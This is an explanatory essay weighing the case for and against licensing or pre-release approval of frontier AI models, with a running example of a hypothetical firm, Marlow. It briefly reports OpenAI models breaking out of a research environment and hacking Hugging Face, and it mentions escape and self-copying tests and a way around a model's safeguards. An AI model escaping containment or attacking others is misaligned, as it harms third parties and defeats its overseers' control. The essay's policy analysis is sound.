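# Licensing-style oversight of AI by experts: the case for and against

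## What licensing-style oversight of AI means

Licensing-style oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is regulation under which a company needs permission from an expert body before it builds or releases a powerful AI system. Most software can be released without permission, and courts deal with any harm afterwards. In the United States, however, a manufacturer cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective, so proposals to treat AI the same way are often called "an FDA for AI". Most of these proposals concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time.

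Licensing, in the strict sense, is any rule that makes an activity unlawful without prior permission from an authority. When each product needs its own clearance, this is usually called pre-release approval. *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a Brookings essay by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives the early example of English alehouses, which Parliament required to have licences in 1552 to curb "abuses and disorders". Since then, licensing has both shut out those who lack a licence and let the authority impose duties on those who hold one.

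### From a lawsuit to a veto

Suppose a company called Marlow has trained a model that writes excellent software and can also, with some extra prompting, find exploitable flaws in a hospital's computer network. Marlow plans to release it on 1 March. Its obligations before then depend on which form of regulation the legislature has chosen.

Under liability alone, Marlow does not have to ask permission or notify anyone. If a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital can sue. The prospect of damages gives Marlow a reason to be careful, but a court examines the model only after the harm is done. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, an early proposal for a federal regulator, Tutt (2017) doubted that courts could assign blame even then. Judges have a workable idea of negligence by a person, but no comparable idea for an algorithm. A bad decision may come from a programming error, flawed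 training data or bad luck, and it can be nearly impossible to tell which. It is also unclear how much responsibility the original developer still bears once other people have copied and modified the code.

A disclosure rule makes Marlow reveal what it knows about the model but does not change the release date. How heavy the rule is depends on how much Marlow must reveal, to whom and when. Tutt used a scale borrowed from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, which runs from a cursory account shown to a small group of outside experts after a delay of years, at the light end, to a thorough account given to the public at once, at the heavy end.

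The next three instruments come from *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) by the economist Milton Friedman, who was writing about doctors, barbers and accountants. He defined registration as a duty to enter one's name on an official list before doing some activity, where the registrar cannot turn anyone away. His example was the taxi driver, whose number in the cab lets a robbed passenger trace him. Under this rule, Marlow would file its name and the model's, then release the model on 1 March as planned. Officials would at least know whom to call about the hospital outage.

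With certification, an expert body vouches for those who pass its test but cannot stop others from operating. In most American states of Friedman's day, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed an exam could call themselves CPAs. If Marlow submitted its model for certification, the testers would discover the hacking ability and withhold their seal, but Marlow could still release it. The company would lose the customers who care about seals, but the criminal would not be among them.

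Licensing in the strict sense is Friedman's third level, where anyone who operates without approval can be fined or jailed. If the licence applies to the developer, Marlow must show that it runs a competent operation, for example with secure data centres and a serious testing programme. Once licensed, it chooses its own release dates, including 1 March. The regulator keeps control through its power to revoke the licence.

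Requiring approval of each model removes that discretion. Marlow must submit this particular model, and if the examiners have not finished by 1 March, the release has to wait. The examiners can also approve a model with conditions. Tutt imagined an agency that approves a driving algorithm for cruise control on highways only, with penalties for using it elsewhere. An agency could similarly approve Marlow's model for vetted security firms but not for the general public.

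Of his three levels, Friedman preferred certification to licensing. He thought it a good "half-way house" because it answers the usual argument for licensing, that customers cannot judge quality for themselves, by giving them information and letting them choose. He took more seriously the argument that an incompetent physician can harm people other than the patient who agreed to the treatment, for example by setting off an epidemic. He still wanted to abolish medical licensing, because he thought it had made care scarcer, more expensive and worse. But a certificate does little to protect third parties, such as the hospital in the example, which never bought anything from Marlow. Much of the case for licensing AI rests on harms of that kind, so Friedman's preference for certification does not carry over to AI without further argument.

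### What needs permission, from whom, and how binding the answer is

People who agree that AI needs licensing can still disagree about what should be licensed and at what stage. A licence could apply to a firm, a model or a use. A rule about uses would let Marlow release its model but would restrict, for example, anyone who wanted to run it inside a power grid. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into assembling computing hardware, training and deployment, and argues that a licence could be required at any of these stages. In its example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. The stage matters because a check at release comes too late for some dangers. If a foreign intelligence service copied the model from a badly secured data centre during training,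 later refusing to let Marlow sell it would not stop that service from using it.

The judges could be civil servants, private auditors or security agencies. Civil servants are the traditional choice. Smith considered the Commerce Department, the Energy Department (which has the national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets) and a new agency, but he worried that the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning, which is concentrated in industry and universities. Under some designs, the government would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess developers. Security agencies know the most about cyberattacks and weapons, but their judgments are hard for outsiders to check because they do much of their work in secret.

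Oversight also differs in whether the experts' judgment is binding. The same experts could run the same tests on Marlow's model but have the power only to publish a report, which leaves the decision to Marlow or to a minister who reads it. If they can forbid the release, they are a gatekeeper, meaning anyone with the power to stop a release, whether an agency, a minister, a court or a licensed auditor. The two roles are harder to separate in practice, because an adviser whose reports must arrive before release can delay the release by working slowly, and a company may treat "voluntary" advice as binding if it fears what else the government might do to it.

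### How a gatekeeper can fail

A false approval clears a dangerous model, as when Marlow's model passes and the hospital loses its network some months later. A false refusal blocks or delays a safe model, which leaves programmers, perhaps including the hospital's own security staff, without a useful tool. With the same tests, a stricter pass mark reduces false approvals but increases false refusals, so reducing both requires better tests.

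Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve those it regulates, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. In Friedman's explanation, barbers turn up at the legislature because they care intensely about the rules of barbering, while their customers hardly think about them. In the Brookings essay, the former FCC chairman gave the example of his own agency's broadcast licences, which once carried expectations of fairness and a diversity of voices. He said the industry got those expectations weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect their holders' business.

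### The proposals of 2017 to 2023

Andrew Tutt was a lawyer at the US Justice Department, writing in a personal capacity, when he published his 2017 article, and his examples come from that period. IBM's Watson, on its way to winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities, and a Tesla on Autopilot had failed to brake for a lorry, killing its driver. The engineers could not say with confidence what had gone wrong in either case. Tutt expected such unexplained failures to become common, because a machine-learning system works out its own way of solving a problem and its makers may not be able to predict or explain the result.

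Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms once their makers had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use and had adequate measures against misuse. He sketched a scale of five types, from the "white box" that follows fixed instructions to a system able to improve itself, and wanted the agency to review only the most opaque and dangerous. For some of these, the safety standard could be numerical. A self-driving car would have to show with 95% statistical confidence that it was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he based on American road deaths in 2012. General-purpose models have no obvious unit of use comparable to miles driven, which may be one reason why later proposals are vaguer about what a system must show to be approved.

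Tutt also anticipated some objections. He thought that leaving the matter to the states would produce differing standards that would stifle innovation more than a single federal rule. Critics complained that federal agencies have tunnel vision and chase whatever risk is in the headlines. Tutt replied with the remedy those critics had suggested, which was to give agencies more expertise and more insulation from politics. People who worry about unelected experts object to that insulation. He expected his proposal to get a cool reception at first, and in an earlier blog post, *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016), he noted that the FDA had gained its powers only after several serious tragedies.

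The idea reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a set level of capability and could revoke their licences. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

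The witnesses wanted different kinds of oversight. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for an FDA-style safety review before any very large-scale deployment, because "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also wanted a monitoring agency that could recall systems already in use. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to regulate uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones, and saw no need for a new agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether a company should need a licence to produce such tools, she said that it potentially should for some of them. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing as models approached artificial general intelligence, which he thought might be a long way off, and not for what models could do in 2023.

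On 8 September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced a framework for legislation. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture. The senators also wanted a right for victims to sue, disclosure of training data and a public database of models and incidents. The framework combined nearly every instrument that Marlow met above, but it did not say that the body must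 approve each model.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but the framework did not become law. The industry's enthusiasm also cooled. At a Senate hearing on competition with China in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025) contrasted this with his testimony two years earlier.

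Until June 2026 Americans were arguing about an institution that did not exist. That month President Trump signed an executive order that offered developers a voluntary review and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. The government had stopped a release without a statute written for the purpose or an independent panel of experts. Supporters of licensing could now argue for a proper procedure, and opponents could cite an actual case of the power they feared. The administration wavered. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing in early July, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser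 Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported. Two weeks later PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) reported on plans for an AI safety regulator after complaints about the curbs. By September Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would let the federal government block releases and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, had described the administration's still unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system. After the November elections Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an appetite for heavy-handed rules among the new members of Congress but expected the prospect of a presidential veto to push them towards lighter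 ones.

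## The case for expert review before release

The hospital in the Marlow example never bought the model, could not have examined it, and learned of the danger when its network went down. Supporters of expert review build their case on people in that position. Laid out as a chain, the argument has five premises:

1. A powerful model can harm people who never bought it or agreed to its risks.
2. Nobody can reverse some of those harms.
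3. Buyers and voters cannot inspect a model for hidden dangers.
4. A developer that holds a model back for more testing loses ground to rivals that do not.
5. Courts act only after the harm, and the damages can exceed what any firm could pay.

Supporters conclude that customers, voters, competitors and judges will not stop every dangerous release, so an expert body with the authority to hold a model back should examine it before release.

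### How well the premises hold up

The premise that AI can harm third parties is the easiest to defend, because such harm has already happened. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. But the simplest version of the proposal, a review at the point of release, would have come too late to prevent this, because the models were still in a research environment.

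Whether anyone can reverse a harm depends a good deal on how the developer distributes the model. Many companies keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so they can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that publishes the weights gives up that option. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that users could strip the safeguards from such "open-weight" models and use them to make biological weapons, and that nobody can contain the models once they are released, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Weights also leak. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on application in February 2023, and that users had posted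 them on several websites within a week. Even when the weights stay private, withdrawing access does not undo harm that has already occurred or eliminate a pathogen that someone has already used the model to design.

Anderljung and colleagues collected cases in which developers did not know what their own models could do or how they could fail. Users discovered that a language model solves problems much better when asked to think step by step. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to spot problems that the model's developers missed.

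The evidence on competition is mostly testimony. Russell told NDTV that leading chief executives privately say they wish they could stop, and that one of them considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would make governments regulate. Bove (2026) reported Russell's view that they would like to disarm but cannot do so unilaterally. These are second-hand accounts of private conversations, and chief executives have reasons to sound reluctant. OpenAI's two-week pause of parts of its training after the Hugging Face attack is some evidence on the other side, but the pause was short and came after the harm.

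Even if courts could assign blame for an algorithm's mistakes, which Tutt doubts, a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose Marlow is worth $10 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but Marlow's own expected loss is only $10 million. A safety programme that cost $50 million and removed the risk would save the public far more than it cost, but it would be a bad investment for Marlow. This gap narrows as the harm shrinks or the company grows. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and a company of that size could pay for the damage from many hospital outages. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore work fairly well for ordinary damage but fail for catastrophes.

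This argument depends most on its premise that the harm would be irreversible. If courts or developers could repair the harm afterwards, the other premises would support compulsory insurance, recalls and stricter liability, none of which would delay release. Anderljung and colleagues accepted this implication and wanted to regulate only models that could cause harms too serious for remedies after the fact.

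The premise about inspection is the most open to doubt. Buyers and voters plainly cannot judge an AI system by inspecting it, but the argument also needs examiners who can. Experts also missed the step-by-step trick and the strange string. If examiners would miss the same things, review would delay releases without making them much safer.

### The founding statement

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared two months after Altman's Senate testimony. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They argued that frontier models differ from other software in three ways: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities spread quickly to people regulators cannot reach.

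Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. The first is a process for writing safety standards, in which researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives keep revising the requirements as the technology changes. The second is visibility, which regulators gain through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third is a way to make developers comply. The mildest option is voluntary certification, which Friedman preferred but Anderljung and colleagues thought would probably not be enough. A stronger option lets a supervisory authority fine offenders or bar them from the market, and the strongest is licensing.

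They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They warned that applying it to the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. If regulators did require licences, licensing deployment alone might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before it is deployed and companies use models internally first. The Hugging Face incident supports this point. They cited two precedents: experimental aircraft, which need special certification before test flights, and the US rules under which most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

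The paper also sketched what should follow from an examination. If the model poses no severe risk, it faces no extra restrictions. If the results are inconclusive, the developer monitors the model closely for, say, 12 months and keeps its weights away from high-risk parties. If the examiners find a severe risk alongside safe uses, the developer has to add safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If nobody can confidently mitigate the severe risks, the developer doesn't release the model and considers deleting it. Marlow's model would probably need identity checks, since the ability that makes it a threat to hospitals is also useful for defending them.

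Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged many of the objections that opponents now raise. Compliance costs slow innovation and could slow safety research. Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and officials could abuse the power to block models for narrow political ends. Reliance on industry for expertise could lead to regulatory capture, and regulators may stretch the definition of "dangerous" over time. Developers might move to countries with laxer rules. Anderljung and colleagues tentatively judged that a narrowly targeted regime could still support useful innovation, but they did not estimate the size of the benefits or the harms.

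They also left open how anyone could write good rules for a technology that its makers do not fully understand. Two of them addressed this question with three other researchers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, watch closely how developers carry them out, and write specific rules later. This approach partly assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at drafting detailed requirements. It also gives the examiner a great deal of discretion in the early years, when expertise is scarcest.

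### Approval as a source of evidence

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, argues that approval systems produce knowledge and confidence as well as preventing harm. A drug company pays for large trials because it cannot sell the drug without them, so the requirement creates evidence that might not otherwise exist. Doctors and patients who cannot run trials themselves then have some reason to trust the drugs on the market. A hospital that wanted to buy Marlow's model would benefit in the same way.

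In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell found that drug-style approval fits frontier models poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define because a model can change with every update or added tool. The harms are so uncertain that examiners may not know what to test for. Risks may spread from one system or user to others, whereas a drug mostly endangers the person who takes it. Responsibility is divided among many parties, from the developer to the businesses that build on its model. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval because of these problems, but they emphasized better tests and learning from lighter forms of regulation.

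The public seems to want an approval process for AI. Anderljung and colleagues cited an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% supported an FDA-like regulator for certain AI systems, and a later survey that put support at 70%. Such polls show that people want examiners, but not whether people would, or should, trust the examiners' verdicts.

### Anthropic's proposal, step by step

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation. The company had until then campaigned mainly for transparency laws, and Amodei (2026) explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He accepted two standard objections to early regulation. The first, which he credited to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. The second, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology's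 effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He thought a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real risks. He had seen the same problem with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort.

Amodei changed his mind because the risks had become specific. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its proposals. Amodei now wanted AI regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a release. In the same essay he complained that drugs take seven or eight years to get through regulatory approval,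 and asked for faster approval of medicines that AI discovers. He sees no contradiction, because he expects AI to make drugs safer and more predictable while AI itself brings new dangers. An opponent could fairly answer that he wants to put AI through the kind of approval process he wants to speed up for drugs.

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, covers only companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A company must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If Marlow earned $200 million and spent $400 million on research, its model would be exempt however good it was at breaking into hospital computer systems. Anthropic recognised that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggested that a threshold based on abilities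 may make sense later.

A covered developer would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It would publish a safety framework and, at least every six months, an overall risk report. It would also publish a report on each significantly more capable or less protected model when deploying it for general access. It would have 15 days to tell the government about a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

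Within six months of the law's enactment, the developer would also have to bring in an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the unredacted reports and access to the most capable models, and would publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's own risk assessment. Since a company might look for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

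A government agency would then look for one of four violations. Three of them concern procedure:

- the developer did not complete and publish the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.

The fourth applies when either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment finds that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could respond with fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, an order to restrict a model already in use.

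Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue and let a court impose the remedy, with temporary measures for imminent dangers. It could act only on the four violations, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could ask for fast judicial review.

Suppose Marlow grows large enough for the framework to cover it. If the evaluator reports that the hacking ability survives the model's safeguards, the agency has grounds to go to court. If the evaluator and Marlow both miss the ability and an intelligence service warns the agency, the agency cannot act on that warning alone. This restriction protects Marlow against a hostile official, but it also makes the agency's ability to protect the public depend on the quality of the evaluator's work.

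The framework is less like aircraft certification than Amodei's essay suggests. Under these provisions, a developer may release a model without prior clearance, unless the agency has found a violation. This is closer to a licence that the authorities can suspend than to pre-release approval. Anthropic asked for a power to block or deter dangerous models, but was less definite about it than about disclosure. It "recommended" the duties to test, publish and submit to evaluation, but presented the blocking power as a set of "possible approaches" that legislators could mix, perhaps beginning with a lighter version.

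### Two arguments for a firmer gate

Third Way, a centrist Washington think tank, wanted something closer to true pre-release approval. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argued that an independent party should judge whether a model is safe before it launches, and that a model that fails must stay off the market. He granted that catastrophic harms from AI were still theoretical, but said the capabilities behind them were already real, especially in cyberattacks.

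Sexton's main argument is that Washington already held a veto over releases and was using it without a predictable procedure, so the choice was between a veto with rules and one without. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, could examine a frontier model only if the developer volunteered it. Yet in June 2026 the government shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting licensing would keep the government out. The argument is weaker on one point, because a new statute would not by itself remove the export-control powers that officials used in June. Unless Congress restricted those powers too, developers would face two government vetoes.

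Sexton set out eight criteria for a vetting system. It should be mandatory for any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, and comprehensive enough to determine whether the model is safe. Oversight should continue during development and after release. Releases should come in tiers, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. In Marlow's case, this would let the hospital's security staff find the holes before criminals could. Decisions should be flexible, meaning limited in time and reversible where possible. Evaluations should be as transparent as practicable, and the burden should be light enough not to deter responsible competitors. Examiners should also consult agencies that hold classified information.

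Some of these criteria conflict. An examiner who relies on classified intelligence cannot fully explain a refusal to the public, and a comprehensive review is hard to do cheaply. Sexton did not rank the criteria or settle on an examiner. He thought CAISI would have clearer authority and easier access to secrets. Private auditors (the IVOs) might work faster and be harder for a White House to pressure, but he thought they could end up approving models without real scrutiny because the labs pay them. He also acknowledged that calling a model safe is an assessment and "not a scientific fact".

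In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said that companies working towards superintelligence must prove their systems are safe and benefit people. He usually compares AI to buildings and aircraft, which must pass inspection before the public may use them. According to his figures, which Koch relayed in a column for *The New World*, society tolerates a nuclear meltdown risk of about one in a million per year. It might accept a one in 100 million risk of human extinction caused by AI, but some chief executives put that risk nearer one in ten, which is ten million times the acceptable level.

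The comparison shows how far the AI industry's own estimate of the risk exceeds what other industries may impose on the public, but it is much harder to use as a test for a particular model. An aviation regulator can count engine failures over many thousands of hours. Nobody can run a model repeatedly and count extinctions, and the one-in-ten figure is a guess by executives. Russell himself told Handelsblatt that "safe" is harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. Read literally, his standard would keep any system that could pose an extinction risk off the market until somebody finds another way to show that the risk is small enough. Daily Baltic reports that, in addition to approval, he has suggested building a security lock into chips, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

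### Whether Anthropic is arguing for itself

When Amodei's essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, made that accusation in August. He called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture" and said Anthropic was using fear to get rules that only it could easily satisfy, at the expense of startups and open-source models. He mocked the resulting agency as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

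Kahn reported Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The framework's thresholds partly support him, because they exempt nearly every startup and would give OpenAI and Google the same duties as Anthropic. But Frazier (2026) noted in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the burden. A company about to pass $500 million in revenue would also have to build a compliance department that its larger rivals already have.

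Kahn sided with Amodei and repeated Russell's quip that anyone who sells sandwiches in San Francisco faces more rules than the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. He argued that food safety rules probably favour the big chains a little, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison supports his case less than he thought, because only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. A rule that discouraged one of them would remove a much larger share of the competition than a rule that closed one restaurant.

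The accusation of self-interest also doesn't refute any of the five premises. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still protect hospitals. The company's motive is a reason to read the thresholds and the evaluator's terms closely, but it isn't evidence that catastrophic harms are reversible. A power to block releases doesn't reliably favour those who ask for it, either. Two days after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's own models, using a power that had none of the safeguards he had proposed.

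## The case that gatekeepers slow innovation and protect incumbents

Economic critics of licensing argue that even honest officials applying sensible rules would approve too little and too late, and that companies that are already large would cope best. This argument does not require bad faith from Anthropic or the examiners. Critics give several separate reasons for it, some of which hold up much better than others.

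### What a central reviewer cannot know

Many opponents of licensing start from the principle of permissionless innovation, which holds that people should generally be free to experiment with a new technology and that anyone who wants to restrict it has to make the case. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, by Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell, recommended this principle as the basis for AI policy. Licensing reverses the burden by requiring developers to show that they should be allowed to proceed.

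Adam Thierer restated the reasoning in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published in June 2026. He described markets as a discovery process in which firms try competing ideas and constant turnover shows which ones work. Officials who controlled AI would have to choose among those ideas themselves. Thierer was arguing against government ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in large AI companies, and he counted "generally applicable regulations" among the better alternatives. Part of his argument still applies to licensing, because a licensing agency would decide which models reach customers even though it would not own AI companies.

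The idea goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners cannot collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is spread among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. An examiner looking at Marlow's coding model would think of software firms and criminals, but probably not of the hospital clerk who wants to merge three incompatible drug inventories.

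*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes why general-purpose models are hard to test. A crash test works because it imitates crashes on real roads, but these models are "taskless", so examiners have no typical use to imitate.

Supporters of a narrow licence can reply that an examiner doesn't have to foresee the clerk's inventories to find out whether the model can break into the hospital's network. That is a good answer if the examiner only has to judge danger, but a refusal is right only if the danger outweighs the benefits, which nobody can list in advance.

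### Delay and updates

Developers often build models in cycles of months, and approval systems tend to move more slowly. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 essay for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro warned that the wait and uncertainty would discourage experiments. If Marlow's model would earn money for 12 months before a rival's better one replaced it, a three-month review would take away a quarter of its commercial life. For a drug with ten years of patent protection left, the same delay would use up only 2.5% of that time.

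Castro also expected AI companies to compete more on "regulatory positioning" and less on technical merit. He wanted Congress to give CAISI more money for its voluntary tests and to improve cybersecurity, since criminals were exploiting badly maintained software long before AI made it easier. Supporters of review would agree about the software but add that repairs take time, and that holding back a model like Marlow's is one way to gain that time.

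Updates make the problem worse. Guha and colleagues asked how large a change to a model must be before the developer has to apply again. One answer, which the FDA has explored for AI medical devices, is to approve a plan of limited future changes along with the device. Such a plan does not cover a move to a different setting or group of patients, and people use general-purpose models in new settings all the time.

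### What compliance costs a small firm

Suppose every developer has to spend the same $20 million a year on tests, documents and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 5% for Marlow, which has $400 million. If Marlow expected a profit of $15 million, it now faces a loss of $5 million, and its investors would do better to put their money elsewhere. The large company also pays $20 million, but if Marlow would have taken $50 million a year of the large company's profits, the large company ends up $30 million a year better off without Marlow as a competitor.

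In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation, because a rule that keeps newcomers out can be worth more to them than it costs. Guha and colleagues feared that AI licensing would work this way. They pointed to the drug industry, where the median cost of bringing a product to market exceeds $1 billion, although that figure includes research as well as approval.

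The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's framework would exempt this version of Marlow if it spends no more than $1 billion a year on research and development. But a company that outgrows an exemption takes on the full cost of compliance at once. If Marlow's revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million, that cost would use up the whole increase. A legislature could soften this by phasing the duties in.

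Thresholds also go out of date. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) pointed out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models in a few years, including those of firms that cannot afford to comply. Anthropic's proposal largely avoids this by combining computing power with revenue or spending. Guha and colleagues worried that a threshold based on computing power can also miss a dangerous model, because small models keep catching up with large ones. Raising the threshold to spare small firms makes this more likely.

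Compliance costs matter much less at the frontier. A company that spends $1 billion on training a model can find another $20 million, and one that cannot raise the $1 billion could not compete there even without the compliance costs. Delay is probably the greater burden for frontier companies, since its cost grows with the revenue at stake.

### Whom the public blames

Milton Friedman argued that FDA officials protect themselves by refusing or delaying too many drugs. An official who approves a harmful drug becomes notorious, while patients who die for lack of a good one do not know whom to blame. The same argument applies to AI examiners. If an examiner approves a model and a hospital's network then goes down, a congressional committee will want to know why. If the examiner refuses a harmless model, hospital staff who would have used it to find weak points in their network may never learn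 that it existed.

Some of this caution is justified, because a false approval can do more damage than a false refusal. The imbalance in blame may also be smaller for AI than for drugs. A developer whose model is stuck in review knows what it is losing, and the largest developers can easily get officials to listen. After companies complained about the export controls of June 2026, the White House was considering a different arrangement within weeks. The bias towards refusal is therefore likely to be strongest against little-known developers.

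### A single target for lobbyists

Ball analyzed AI regulation using public choice economics, which treats regulators, politicians and lobbyists as people who respond to their own incentives. He expected AI companies to influence any agency that oversaw them, but he was at least as worried about other interest groups. Schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies all have reasons to fear advanced AI, and they include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator would give them all one "chokepoint" at which to ask for slower development or less useful products. They might ask that licensed professionals review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball cited a bill in the Nevada Senate as an example.

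He accepted that these groups have every right to lobby. But he thought legislators should settle conflicts between consumers and professions, and that a technical agency would let them avoid doing so. He preferred a system in which private overseers compete for developers' business.

How much lobbying an agency attracts depends on its powers. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act on only four violations, none of which concerns jobs or professional fees, so a bar association would gain little by lobbying it. An agency with a general duty to make AI beneficial would be a much better target. Narrow powers can widen over time, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. But the Nevada bill shows that legislators will listen to professions even without an AI agency, and Ball conceded that these pressures will arise under every form of regulation.

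### Depending on the companies for knowledge

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing it. Ball noted that a regulator finds it hard not to defer to a company that understands its technology far better than the regulator does. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, used the term "thin political markets" for fields that so few people understand that those few have outsized influence. AI regulators have small budgets compared with the companies, struggle to hire technical staff and cannot easily see proprietary information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warned that haste increases the risk of capture, because lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies for advice.

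Ball doubted that Congress would pay for a regulator able to resist this. His example was the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties often supported its work, but it lacked the money to do the job properly and relied on outdated computer systems. For Marlow, a similarly underfunded agency would mean a longer queue.

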